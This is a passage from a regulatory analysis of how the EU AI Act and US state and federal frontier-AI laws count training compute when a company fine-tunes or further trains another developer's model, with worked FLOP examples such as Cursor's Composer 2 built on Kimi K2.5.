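An open-weight model with 100 billion parameters might take 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a figure its developer keeps secret. A third of that is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 2.8 trillion tokens of further training. Because the figure is secret, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies, which is 50 times lower and covers only 56 billion tokens. A legal publisher that trained the model on 200 billion tokens of court decisions would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 2.4% of the base model's training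 compute but more than three times the substitute threshold, so the publisher would become a provider.

The substitute is this strict because it in effect assumes that the base model only just reached 10^23 FLOP. The further the base is above that level, the stricter the substitute is compared with the true third, up to a factof almost 100 for a base just under 10^25 FLOP. The difference is usually smaller for systemic-risk models, where the substitute assumes a base of 10^25 FLOP. If the base actually used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the substitute is four times stricter than the true third.

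The publisher therefore has good reason to make an estimate, and even a crude one will help. The publisher can read the parameter count from the model's files. If it assumes that the base model had only 3.3 trillion training tokens, the lowest count among the Commission's examples, the formula gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, over five times what the publisher used. The assumed token count is too low, but this only lowers the threshold and makes the test stricter than it should be.

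For a model with public weights, then, it should rarely be true that a modifier "cannot estimate" the base's compute. The substitutes matter more for models that customers can fine-tune only through an online interface, and whose parameter count may also be secret. A customer might not know whether such a base is a systemic-risk model, and therefore which of the two substitutes applies, and these differ by a factor of 100.

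### Two meanings of "training compute"

B and M are difficult to interpret because the annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. The narrower definition, for ordinary general-purpose models, covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The cumulative definition applies to systemic-risk models and to deciding whether a model belongs in that category.

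The cumulative amount generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data. Developers can leave out compute for safety tests and other evaluations, for research that only added to their staff's knowledge, and for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out operations that a training run repeats only to save memory.

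Because the cumulative amount also includes the training of any weights that the developer started from, the EU uses the base's compute in opposite ways for its two questions:

- Is the modifier a provider? Yes, normally, if M > B / 3.
- Does the modified model belong in the systemic-risk class? The EU presumes so if B + M > 10^25.

A larger base model makes the modifier less likely to count as a provider and the modified model more likely to exceed the threshold. This is a problem when the modified model exceeds the threshold but the change is too small to make the modifier its provider.

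The choice of definition can also decide whether a modifier passes one third. The company in the running example spent 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a base model trained with 8 × 10^24, a ratio of 31%. If it also had another model generate a trillion tokens of private training data, that took a further 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and including it brings the ratio to 34%, above one third. The Commission does not explain which definition applies when the modification itself takes the model over the 10^25 threshold. The narrower definition, which leaves out the data generation, seems right because the base is below 10^25 and the question is not whether the model is a systemic-risk model. But the finished model's total is above 10^25, and for a model in that class all of this compute counts.

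The test is also uncertain when the base is itself a derivative. The rule on starting weights refers to the cumulative count, and the Commission does not make clear whether an ordinary base's earlier ancestors belong in B. Even if the dispute over Pangu's ancestry were settled, the company fine-tuning it might therefore still not know whether its ratio is 40%, without Qwen's training, or 18%, with it.

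### A model above the threshold with nobody to report it

Without the generated data, the running example totals 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the original provider's own model is below it, and the modifier, at 31%, is not a provider by the compute criterion. Only providers have to notify the Commission, so on a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody has to tell it about the modified model.

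The AI Office addressed this in its April draft. Someone who modified an ordinary model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute for the base model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if they knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office pointed out that otherwise no one would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so. The Commission left this rule out of the section on modifiers in the July guidelines and did not explain why there.

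The modifier arguably still has to notify the Commission. A significant change in systemic risk is enough to make someone a provider, whatever the ratio, and this company has pushed the model past the threshold at which the EU presumes capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The Act also defines a provider simply as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. But the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and a company that correctly calculates a ratio of 31% has some right to rely on that.

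The legal argument for notifying seems slightly stronger, although the compute criterion supports not notifying. A company in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office, because the Commission can fine providers that fail to notify.

If B is the original model's training compute and M is the compute used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when M is more than B / 3. The total, B + M, passes 10^25 when M is more than 10^25 − B. The total can pass 10^25 before the modifier becomes a provider only if B is above 7.5 × 10^24.

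| Base B (FLOP) | Total passes 10^25 when M exceeds | Modifier becomes a provider when M exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

With a base model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, there is no gap, because the modifier is already a provider when the total reaches the threshold. With a base model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification using just over 1% of the base's compute takes the model above the threshold, but the modifier stays below one third until it has used 33 times that much.

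A single modification in the gap cannot bring the total above 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gap covers only models slightly above the threshold, although several modifiers in succession could go further. The gap may still matter more than its size suggests, because developers who want to avoid the duties for systemic-risk models have an incentive to stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP, and such models are the easiest for a modifier to push over the threshold.

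### The same base with slightly more training

If the company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24, the ratio rises to 37.5% and the company becomes a provider. The extra compute covers training on about 0.8 trillion more tokens. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company's model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. If the EU counted only the company's own training, the model would be at less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

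The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan their compute before a large run, so the two weeks can begin before training does. The notification must include the amount of compute to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10^25, and how the company estimated it. Providers submit it through the EU's secure platform, EU SEND, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

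In the same notification, the company can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and so does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, here by only 10%. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. While the Commission considers the case, the company has to carry out all the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

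A company planning a run of this size could avoid all of these obligations by training on slightly less data. With a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the resulting model's total training compute would still be above 10^25 FLOP, but the run would use less than one third of the original model's training compute.

### Composer 2

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reportedly built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor reportedly contributed most of the finished model's training compute. If so, M is larger than B, and the ratio is over 100%, more than three times the one-third threshold, even without an estimate of B. Cursor would then be a clear case of a downstream company becoming a provider, and a rare one, since the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

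The model's class does depend on the base model's training compute. The total is more than twice that amount, so it is above 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took 5 × 10^24 FLOP or more. Cursor would then have the duties of a systemic-risk provider even if Moonshot did not. If Kimi K2.5 took less, the class depends on exactly how much compute Cursor added.

It would be hard to argue that Composer 2, as a coding model, is not general-purpose, since it started from a general model and has probably kept many of that model's abilities. The AI Office was open to this kind of argument in its April draft, which gave the example of a model trained only on code, whose provider might be able to show that it performs a narrow set of tasks. The Commission left that example out of the July text, where it counts code as a kind of text.

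A better objection is that some of Cursor's compute may not count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and the developer trains it on some of them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so a developer who generates ten tokens for each one it trains on uses only 6 of every 26 operations, or 23%, for the training step. The cumulative definition covers all 26. Under the narrower definition for ordinary models, it isn't clear whether generating the answers contributes "directly" to updating the parameters. If it doesn't, a modifier whose total compute equals the base model's could end up at 23% of the base's compute, below the one-third threshold. At the same ten-to-one ratio, Cursor would need to have supplied about 59% of the finished model's compute to be sure of passing the threshold.

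This matters beyond Cursor, because generating answers could account for a growing share of the compute in modifications as developers do more reinforcement learning.

### What a new provider has to do

The duties differ greatly between the two classes. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to answer only for the modification. It must:

- document the modification for the AI Office and for companies that build the model into their products
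- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the data it trained on
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based outside it

In each case the duty covers what the modifier changed and the data it added, and the modifier can rely on the original provider's documents for the base model. Endal and colleagues call these obligations manageable and note that most companies need such records for other reasons.

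Modifiers who release the result under a free and open-source licence, publish the weights and charge nothing for access do not need the documentation or an EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if it limits use to research or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. A modifier whose base model has such terms will often have to pass them on, and would then lose the exemption.

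Providers of systemic-risk models must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the hardware from theft. The open-source exemptions do not apply. A modifier takes on these duties if its base was already a systemic-risk model and the modification passed one third, or, as in the case above, if the base was an ordinary model and the total passed 10^25.

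The AI Office wrote in its April draft that these duties are not limited to the modification and that the modifier should assess the model's risks afresh, using whatever information is available about the base. The July text omits this, but it is hard to see how the duties could work otherwise. A company can describe its new training data separately from the old, but it can only test the model as a whole. This work may be harder for the modifier than it was for the original provider, because the modifier did not choose the base's training data and may know little about it.

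Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that someone who substantially modifies such a model after August 2025 could have provider duties before the original provider does, and that it is unclear how the modifier is supposed to meet them. Documentation limited to the modification is meant to complement the base model's documentation, which may not exist yet.

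### Changes that nobody has to document

A modifier below the one-third threshold normally has none of these duties. The original provider must keep its documentation up to date, but only for its own model and the changes it later makes to that model. If an independent company retrains the model below the threshold and sells it on, no one is obliged to record what changed, so the buyer may receive documentation that describes the original model rather than the one they bought.

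Endal and colleagues come close to this criticism when they warn that a modification can take little compute and still substantially alter a model's risks, and that the base model's compute may be hard to estimate without information from its provider. Their cautious advice is to treat every adaptation as if it might trigger provider duties and to keep records of it, though they acknowledge that such records "may not be mandatory". Their less cautious alternative is to assume provider duties only when a change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or passes the compute threshold. A company that does this may need a stronger justification if someone challenges it.

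The one-third test can leave a large amount of training undocumented. A developer who trains a language model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP will normally have to publish a data summary, but a company that uses more than 20 times as much compute, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, to retrain a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not. That is enough compute to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 4.3 trillion tokens of text, which the company has no duty to describe under these rules.

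The Commission argues that a lower threshold would burden many developers, and its General FAQ presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of them build on existing models freely. That is a good reason not to impose the full set of provider duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model. It is a weaker reason for requiring nothing, because a modifier could quickly write a short note naming the base model, the number of tokens and the sources of the data. The AI Act's separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, will cover some modified models once a company builds them into such a system. They won't help a developer who downloads a retrained model to build a general chatbot.

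### Status of the rules in 2026

The July text was formally a draft whose content the Commission had approved, and the Commission now offers the guidelines in all 24 official EU languages. The test has not changed. In its AI Act FAQ, as it stood in April 2026, the Commission gives the same one-third criterion and the same two substitute values, still calls the criterion primarily forward-looking, and still puts the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

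Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and the substitute value for systemic-risk bases, defined as a third of the threshold, would change with it. An increase would relieve many modifiers, but it wouldn't close the gap in notification, which always lies between three quarters of the threshold and the threshold itself. At a threshold of 10^26, the gap would affect bases between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26.

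The Commission has had few staff to enforce the Act since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A unit of that size is unlikely to recalculate the ratios of many small modifiers. It will probably learn about them from the companies themselves or from downstream businesses, which have the right to complain about a model's provider. A company that wrongly decides it is below one third may therefore hear nothing for years, so it should keep its calculation and the assumptions behind its estimate of the base model's compute in case it is asked for them later.

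## How US and other laws count a modified model's compute

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly used a single threshold, 10^26 operations, without a fraction like the EU's one third. The laws of California and New York clearly count a base model's training compute when classifying a derivative, but they leave unclear whether that compute also makes whoever modified the model responsible for it.

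### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Two of its definitions matter here, and Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces both:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".
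- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications for a frontier model.

Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $7,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. The total is 1.2001 × 10^26 FLOP, so the firm's version is a frontier model, like the base model. Whether the firm is a frontier developer depends on whose computing power the second definition refers to.

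If only the firm's own compute counts, it is not a frontier developer, because it used a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

If the base model's compute also counts, the firm is a frontier developer. The second definition refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run with no mention of who carried it out. On this reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, however little compute they add.

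The own-compute reading fits the words better. The definition requires the person to have trained a frontier model or started to. If the base model's compute always counted, everyone who had trained a frontier model would have "used" enough compute, and the separate compute requirement would matter only for training runs still under way. Courts usually try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. SB 53 also doesn't define "trained", so the firm could argue that $7,000 of fine-tuning does not amount to training a frontier model.

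Counting the base model's compute would also have odd results. A frontier developer has much heavier duties if it is "large", meaning that its annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. That revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain above the threshold that fine-tuned the same model to answer customers' questions would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons.

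The legislature probably didn't intend this. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from the month the governor signed it, describes the main targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and have over $500 million in revenue. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that for now the law will probably apply only to the largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, however, describes frontier developers as those who trained or started training a frontier model, without mentioning their own compute. None of the three discusses a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, so they are weak evidence for either reading.

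### What the small firm would have to do

If the base model's compute counts, the small firm's duties are still fairly light. Before it releases its version, it must publish a short transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The firm can put this in the model card. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are at risk. A cautious firm could add the missing items to its model card, which would take less time than getting a legal opinion on the definition.

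If only the firm's own compute counts, the firm has none of these duties, and it is unclear who is responsible for its version. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law doesn't specify whether that includes a copy that another company has changed.

SB 53 may still cover such copies indirectly. A large frontier developer has to manage the foreseeable risk that deploying its model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the law's definition of "deploy" includes making the model available for others to modify. A large developer that publishes its weights therefore arguably has to consider what others might do to them. The modified copy is still legally a frontier model, which supports this reading because a catastrophic risk has to involve one.

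### Two companies below the threshold

The own-compute reading works well for the small firm but badly when two companies share the training more evenly. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.5 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. On this reading neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report incidents.

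This gap is larger than the EU's, which ends at 1.33 times the threshold for a single modification. In California, two companies that each stayed just below 10^26 could together reach almost twice the threshold. Counting the base model's compute would close the gap by making the second company responsible, so a court might prefer that reading here, even though it would be unreasonable for the small firm.

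The legislature could solve both problems by counting the base model's compute but requiring the modifier to have added some minimum amount. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and it could propose this change then. The department can only recommend changes because legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

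### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied California's definitions almost word for word. The amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on the New York State Senate website counts the same kinds of later training toward the 10^26 total and uses the same phrase about what the person "has used, or intends to use". Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes both laws as counting cumulative compute. The small firm therefore faces the same uncertainty in both states.

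According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of New York's law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, and also any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation. A small distilled model would have been a frontier model however little compute its own training had used. The amendment removed the cost threshold and the distillation rule. To be covered now, a distilled model has to pass 10^26 operations under the ordinary counting rule, which doesn't mention the teacher's training.

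New York also differs from California in a few ways that matter to modifiers:

- The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models, so a university laboratory there could fine-tune an open-weight frontier model for research without worrying about the definition.
- The main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. If the small firm did count as a frontier developer, it would have duties but would not face these penalties for neglecting them.
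- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. If the base's compute counts, the supermarket chain would have to do both.

The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. A company that releases a derivative nationwide therefore has to check at least three sets of definitions.

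### The vetoed SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was much clearer about who would be responsible for a derivative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, gives two ways a model could become a "covered model". A developer could train it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

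Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on that scale became its developer and took on all of a developer's duties. These included writing a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down, and assessing before release whether it could cause mass casualties or similar harm. A smaller fine-tune produced only a "covered model derivative" and did not make the person responsible for it a developer.

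Responsibility for these smaller changes stayed largely with the original developer, who had to take reasonable steps to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The duty to be able to shut models down applied only to copies the developer controlled. The small firm's 10^22 FLOP is one three-thousandth of the amount needed to create a new covered model, so the firm would have had no developer duties, and the company that trained the base model would have had to plan for modifications like this one.

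The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 30% of 10^26, so for a base model that only just qualified, it would have worked much like the EU's one-third test. But the threshold was a fixed amount, so it would have been only 3% of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP base model. The bill partly allowed for this by letting a state agency revise both thresholds from 2027.

Because of the cost conditions, whether a model was covered depended on the price of computing. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $84 million, too little to be a covered model, so no fine-tune of it could have become one in this way either. Pistillo and Villalobos use an estimate of around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, at which the same base would cost about $120 million and be covered. Under the bill, developers had to use average cloud prices at the start of training, so a model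 might have been covered when an identical one trained later, at lower prices, was not.

There was also a gap for bases below 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning created a new covered model only if the base was already covered, so on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, fine-tuning a smaller base would not have counted at all. The model from the earlier example, with 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one company and 6 × 10^25 from another, would not have been covered despite its total of 1.5 × 10^26. The same could have been true if a single company had done all the training and called the second stage fine-tuning.

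A May 2024 draft might have covered some of these models, because it also included models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Applying that test would have required a judgement about performance. The final version had only the numerical thresholds.

The table shows when the modifier would take on a developer's duties, assuming that the models and modifications meet SB 1047's cost conditions.

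| Base + modification (FLOP) | SB 53, own compute only | SB 53, base included | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 + 10^22 | No | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 + 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 + 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three give the same result only in the last row, where the modifier's own training would be enough to make a frontier model from scratch. Under the EU's one-third test, the modifier would normally become a provider in the last two rows.

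SB 1047 seems to have had the most sensible rule for large base models, since it left small modifiers alone and still made someone responsible for their models. But the rule depended on the original developer anticipating what strangers would do with the weights, which is much harder if the company publishes them than if it keeps them on its own servers. SB 53 is a narrower law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the California and New York laws impose duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors.

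### Texts that do not mention fine-tuning

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward that total. A developer could have argued that a base model's 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a later run's 4 × 10^25 were separate amounts, each below the threshold. The government could have replied that the finished model was "trained using" both. The order also did not specify who would have to report if different companies had carried out the two runs.

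Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace the 10^26 figure with more detailed technical conditions, which could have settled how to count a modified model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in January 2025 that the Secretary had not yet done so, and President Trump revoked the order that month.

Pistillo and Villalobos considered fixing the order by adding the word "cumulative", as in the EU's AI Act, but thought this would be too broad. It would have covered every small round of fine-tuning, even those meant to make a model safer, and regulators would have struggled to keep track. Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the time. California nevertheless chose a cumulative count with no minimum. Counting small fine-tunes does little harm when classifying a model, because each one hardly changes the total. The problem Pistillo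 and Villalobos feared arises only if everyone who fine-tunes a large model also counts as a frontier developer.

In March 2024, a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law that would cover foundation models that reach "a certain level in aspects such as compute, parameters, or scale of use". This wording doesn't specify whether the base model's compute counts toward a derivative's total, but a derivative could still qualify through its size or number of users.

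### The federal bills

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. Like California's law, the July text counts the original training run and later fine-tuning towards 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer differently, as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications. It omits California's phrase about what the person "has used, or intends to use".

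This makes it harder for the small firm to argue that only its own compute counts. The firm could still claim that it trained the model "using" only 10^22 FLOP, but the text no longer separates the person's compute from the model's.

If the firm did count as a frontier developer, it would be in the lowest of three tiers. To reach the middle tier, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each tier carries the duties of the ones below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the spending condition would keep the supermarket chain out of the higher tiers. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier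 AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would have exempted the smallest modifiers however their compute was counted.

The July text also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model, neither of which takes any training compute. The original developer would therefore have to consider the risks when it makes modification possible, before anyone modifies the model.

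This definition fits poorly with the compute count, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". If the term has the same meaning there, the only other changes that count are changes in deployment, which usually involve no training. A developer could then argue that continued pretraining does not count, because it is neither fine-tuning in the usual sense nor reinforcement learning. California's "other material modifications" has no such definition and covers continued pretraining more easily. The drafters probably did not intend the difference. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes advantages to having Congress set the basic definition and an agency fill in and update the technical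 details.

The July bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised version with two other major bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

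Their comparison covers testing, licensing and liability but not how the bills treat derivatives. That treatment could matter more under the bills than under the state laws. If the MONITOR Act's approval rule applied to every fine-tune of a covered model, the small firm would need the government's permission to release a $7,000 modification, whereas in California the worst case is a transparency report and a duty to report incidents. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the uncertainty in California and New York could continue even if Congress passed one of them.

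### The laws side by side

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Base's compute included? | Trigger for the modifier | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in classifying the model; disputed for the developer | More than 10^26 of its own compute, or any training that leaves the total above 10^26, depending on the reading | The original developer for its own model; the modifier only if it meets the trigger |
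| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | No, but the base had to be a covered model | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | The modifier above the trigger; mainly the original developer below it |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked in January 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Developers of models above 10^26; modifiers not mentioned |
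| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (US) | Not law; Trahan has since revised it | Yes, in classifying the model; less clear for the developer | Training a model whose total is above 10^26, possibly including the base | The frontier developer, with heavier duties at higher revenue and AI spending |

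## Continued pretraining, longer context and rolling updates

The company that trains a base model further is often the one that made it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have each released a model, trained its weights on more data and released the result under a new name. In the EU, all of this training counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the European Commission normally treats the result as the same model, however large the update. Another developer that did the same training could become the provider of a new model.

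### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a developer takes an already trained model and keeps training it to predict the next token, using new data or a new mix of data. The compute calculation is the same as for the original pretraining, so if the model stays the same size, the ratio of new compute to old is approximately the ratio of new training tokens to old.

Adapting a model to another language can take very little compute. *RedWhale* (2024) describes a Korean model made by training an existing model on 9.7 billion tokens, using one Nvidia H100 chip for about 498 hours. Assuming 40% utilisation, the paper estimates the compute at about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost roughly $500 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. That is 2% of the compute an outsider would need to pass one third of the training compute of even the smallest model that the EU normally counts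 as general-purpose. The developers also built a tokenizer suited to Korean, which splits the same text into fewer tokens and so reduces the compute needed to train on it. Two companies with different tokenizers could therefore train a model on the same Korean texts and report different amounts of compute.

Alibaba's specialised models took far more training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 models and describes them as the foundation for a coding model and a mathematics model. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) puts the training set at over 5.5 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder, about 31% of the base's amount, and over 1 trillion for Qwen2.5-Math, about 6%. An outsider would pass one third of the base's amount at 6 trillion tokens, and "over 5.5 trillion" leaves open whether the coding model's training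 set was that large. If Alibaba trained on some of the data twice, the second pass would count too.

Moonshot updated Kimi K2 by training it on 105% as many tokens as its original pretraining used. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it started with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from near the end of K2's pretraining on 15 trillion text tokens. It then added 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by 700 billion tokens of longer material. K2 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so the formula gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for K2 and 5.9 × 10^24 for K2.5, including K2's pretraining. Both figures leave out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

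Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, is the clearest example of a company doing large-scale further training on another developer's model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, a short round of fine-tuning and then a large amount of reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor executive Lee Robinson as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share at 85%.

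If 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the total is about 2.4 × 10^25, and if it is 15% of Composer 2.5's, that total is about 3.9 × 10^25. Both are well above 10^25, while Kimi K2.5 is probably below it, so the heavier EU duties would fall on Cursor and not on Moonshot. The base's share of Composer 2 would have to be at least 59%, rather than a quarter, to bring the total down to 10^25. However, Cursor may have measured its share in chip time or money. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its number format, so a share of chip time can differ from a share of FLOP.

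| Update | Who did it | Base's tokens | New tokens | New training ÷ base's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math | Original developer | 18 trillion | Over 1 trillion | About 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1 | Original developer | 14.8 trillion | 0.84 trillion | 5.7%, higher in FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Coder | Original developer | 18 trillion | Over 5.5 trillion | About 31% |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | Original developer | 15 trillion | 15.7 trillion | 105% |
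| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | Outsider | 30.7 trillion | Not published | About 300% |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.5 | Outsider | 30.7 trillion | Not published | About 570% |

A large increase in compute does not guarantee an equally large change in test results. Cursor made Composer 2 by adding three times the compute of its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 and Cursor reported 73.7% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 50.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.7% for Composer 2. The two companies ran the tests with different software around the model, so small differences mean little.

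Cursor found that continued pretraining helped the later stages. It trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with different amounts of continued pretraining but the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This supports counting the stages together, because the reinforcement learning would have been less effective without the earlier training.

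### Training for longer context

A model's context is the amount of text it can process at once. A model trained only on short texts usually performs poorly on long ones, partly because it hasn't learned to handle positions so far apart. Developers therefore rescale the signals that encode each token's position and train the model on long documents. Moonshot did most of K2.5's new training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then moved to 32,768 and finally 262,144.

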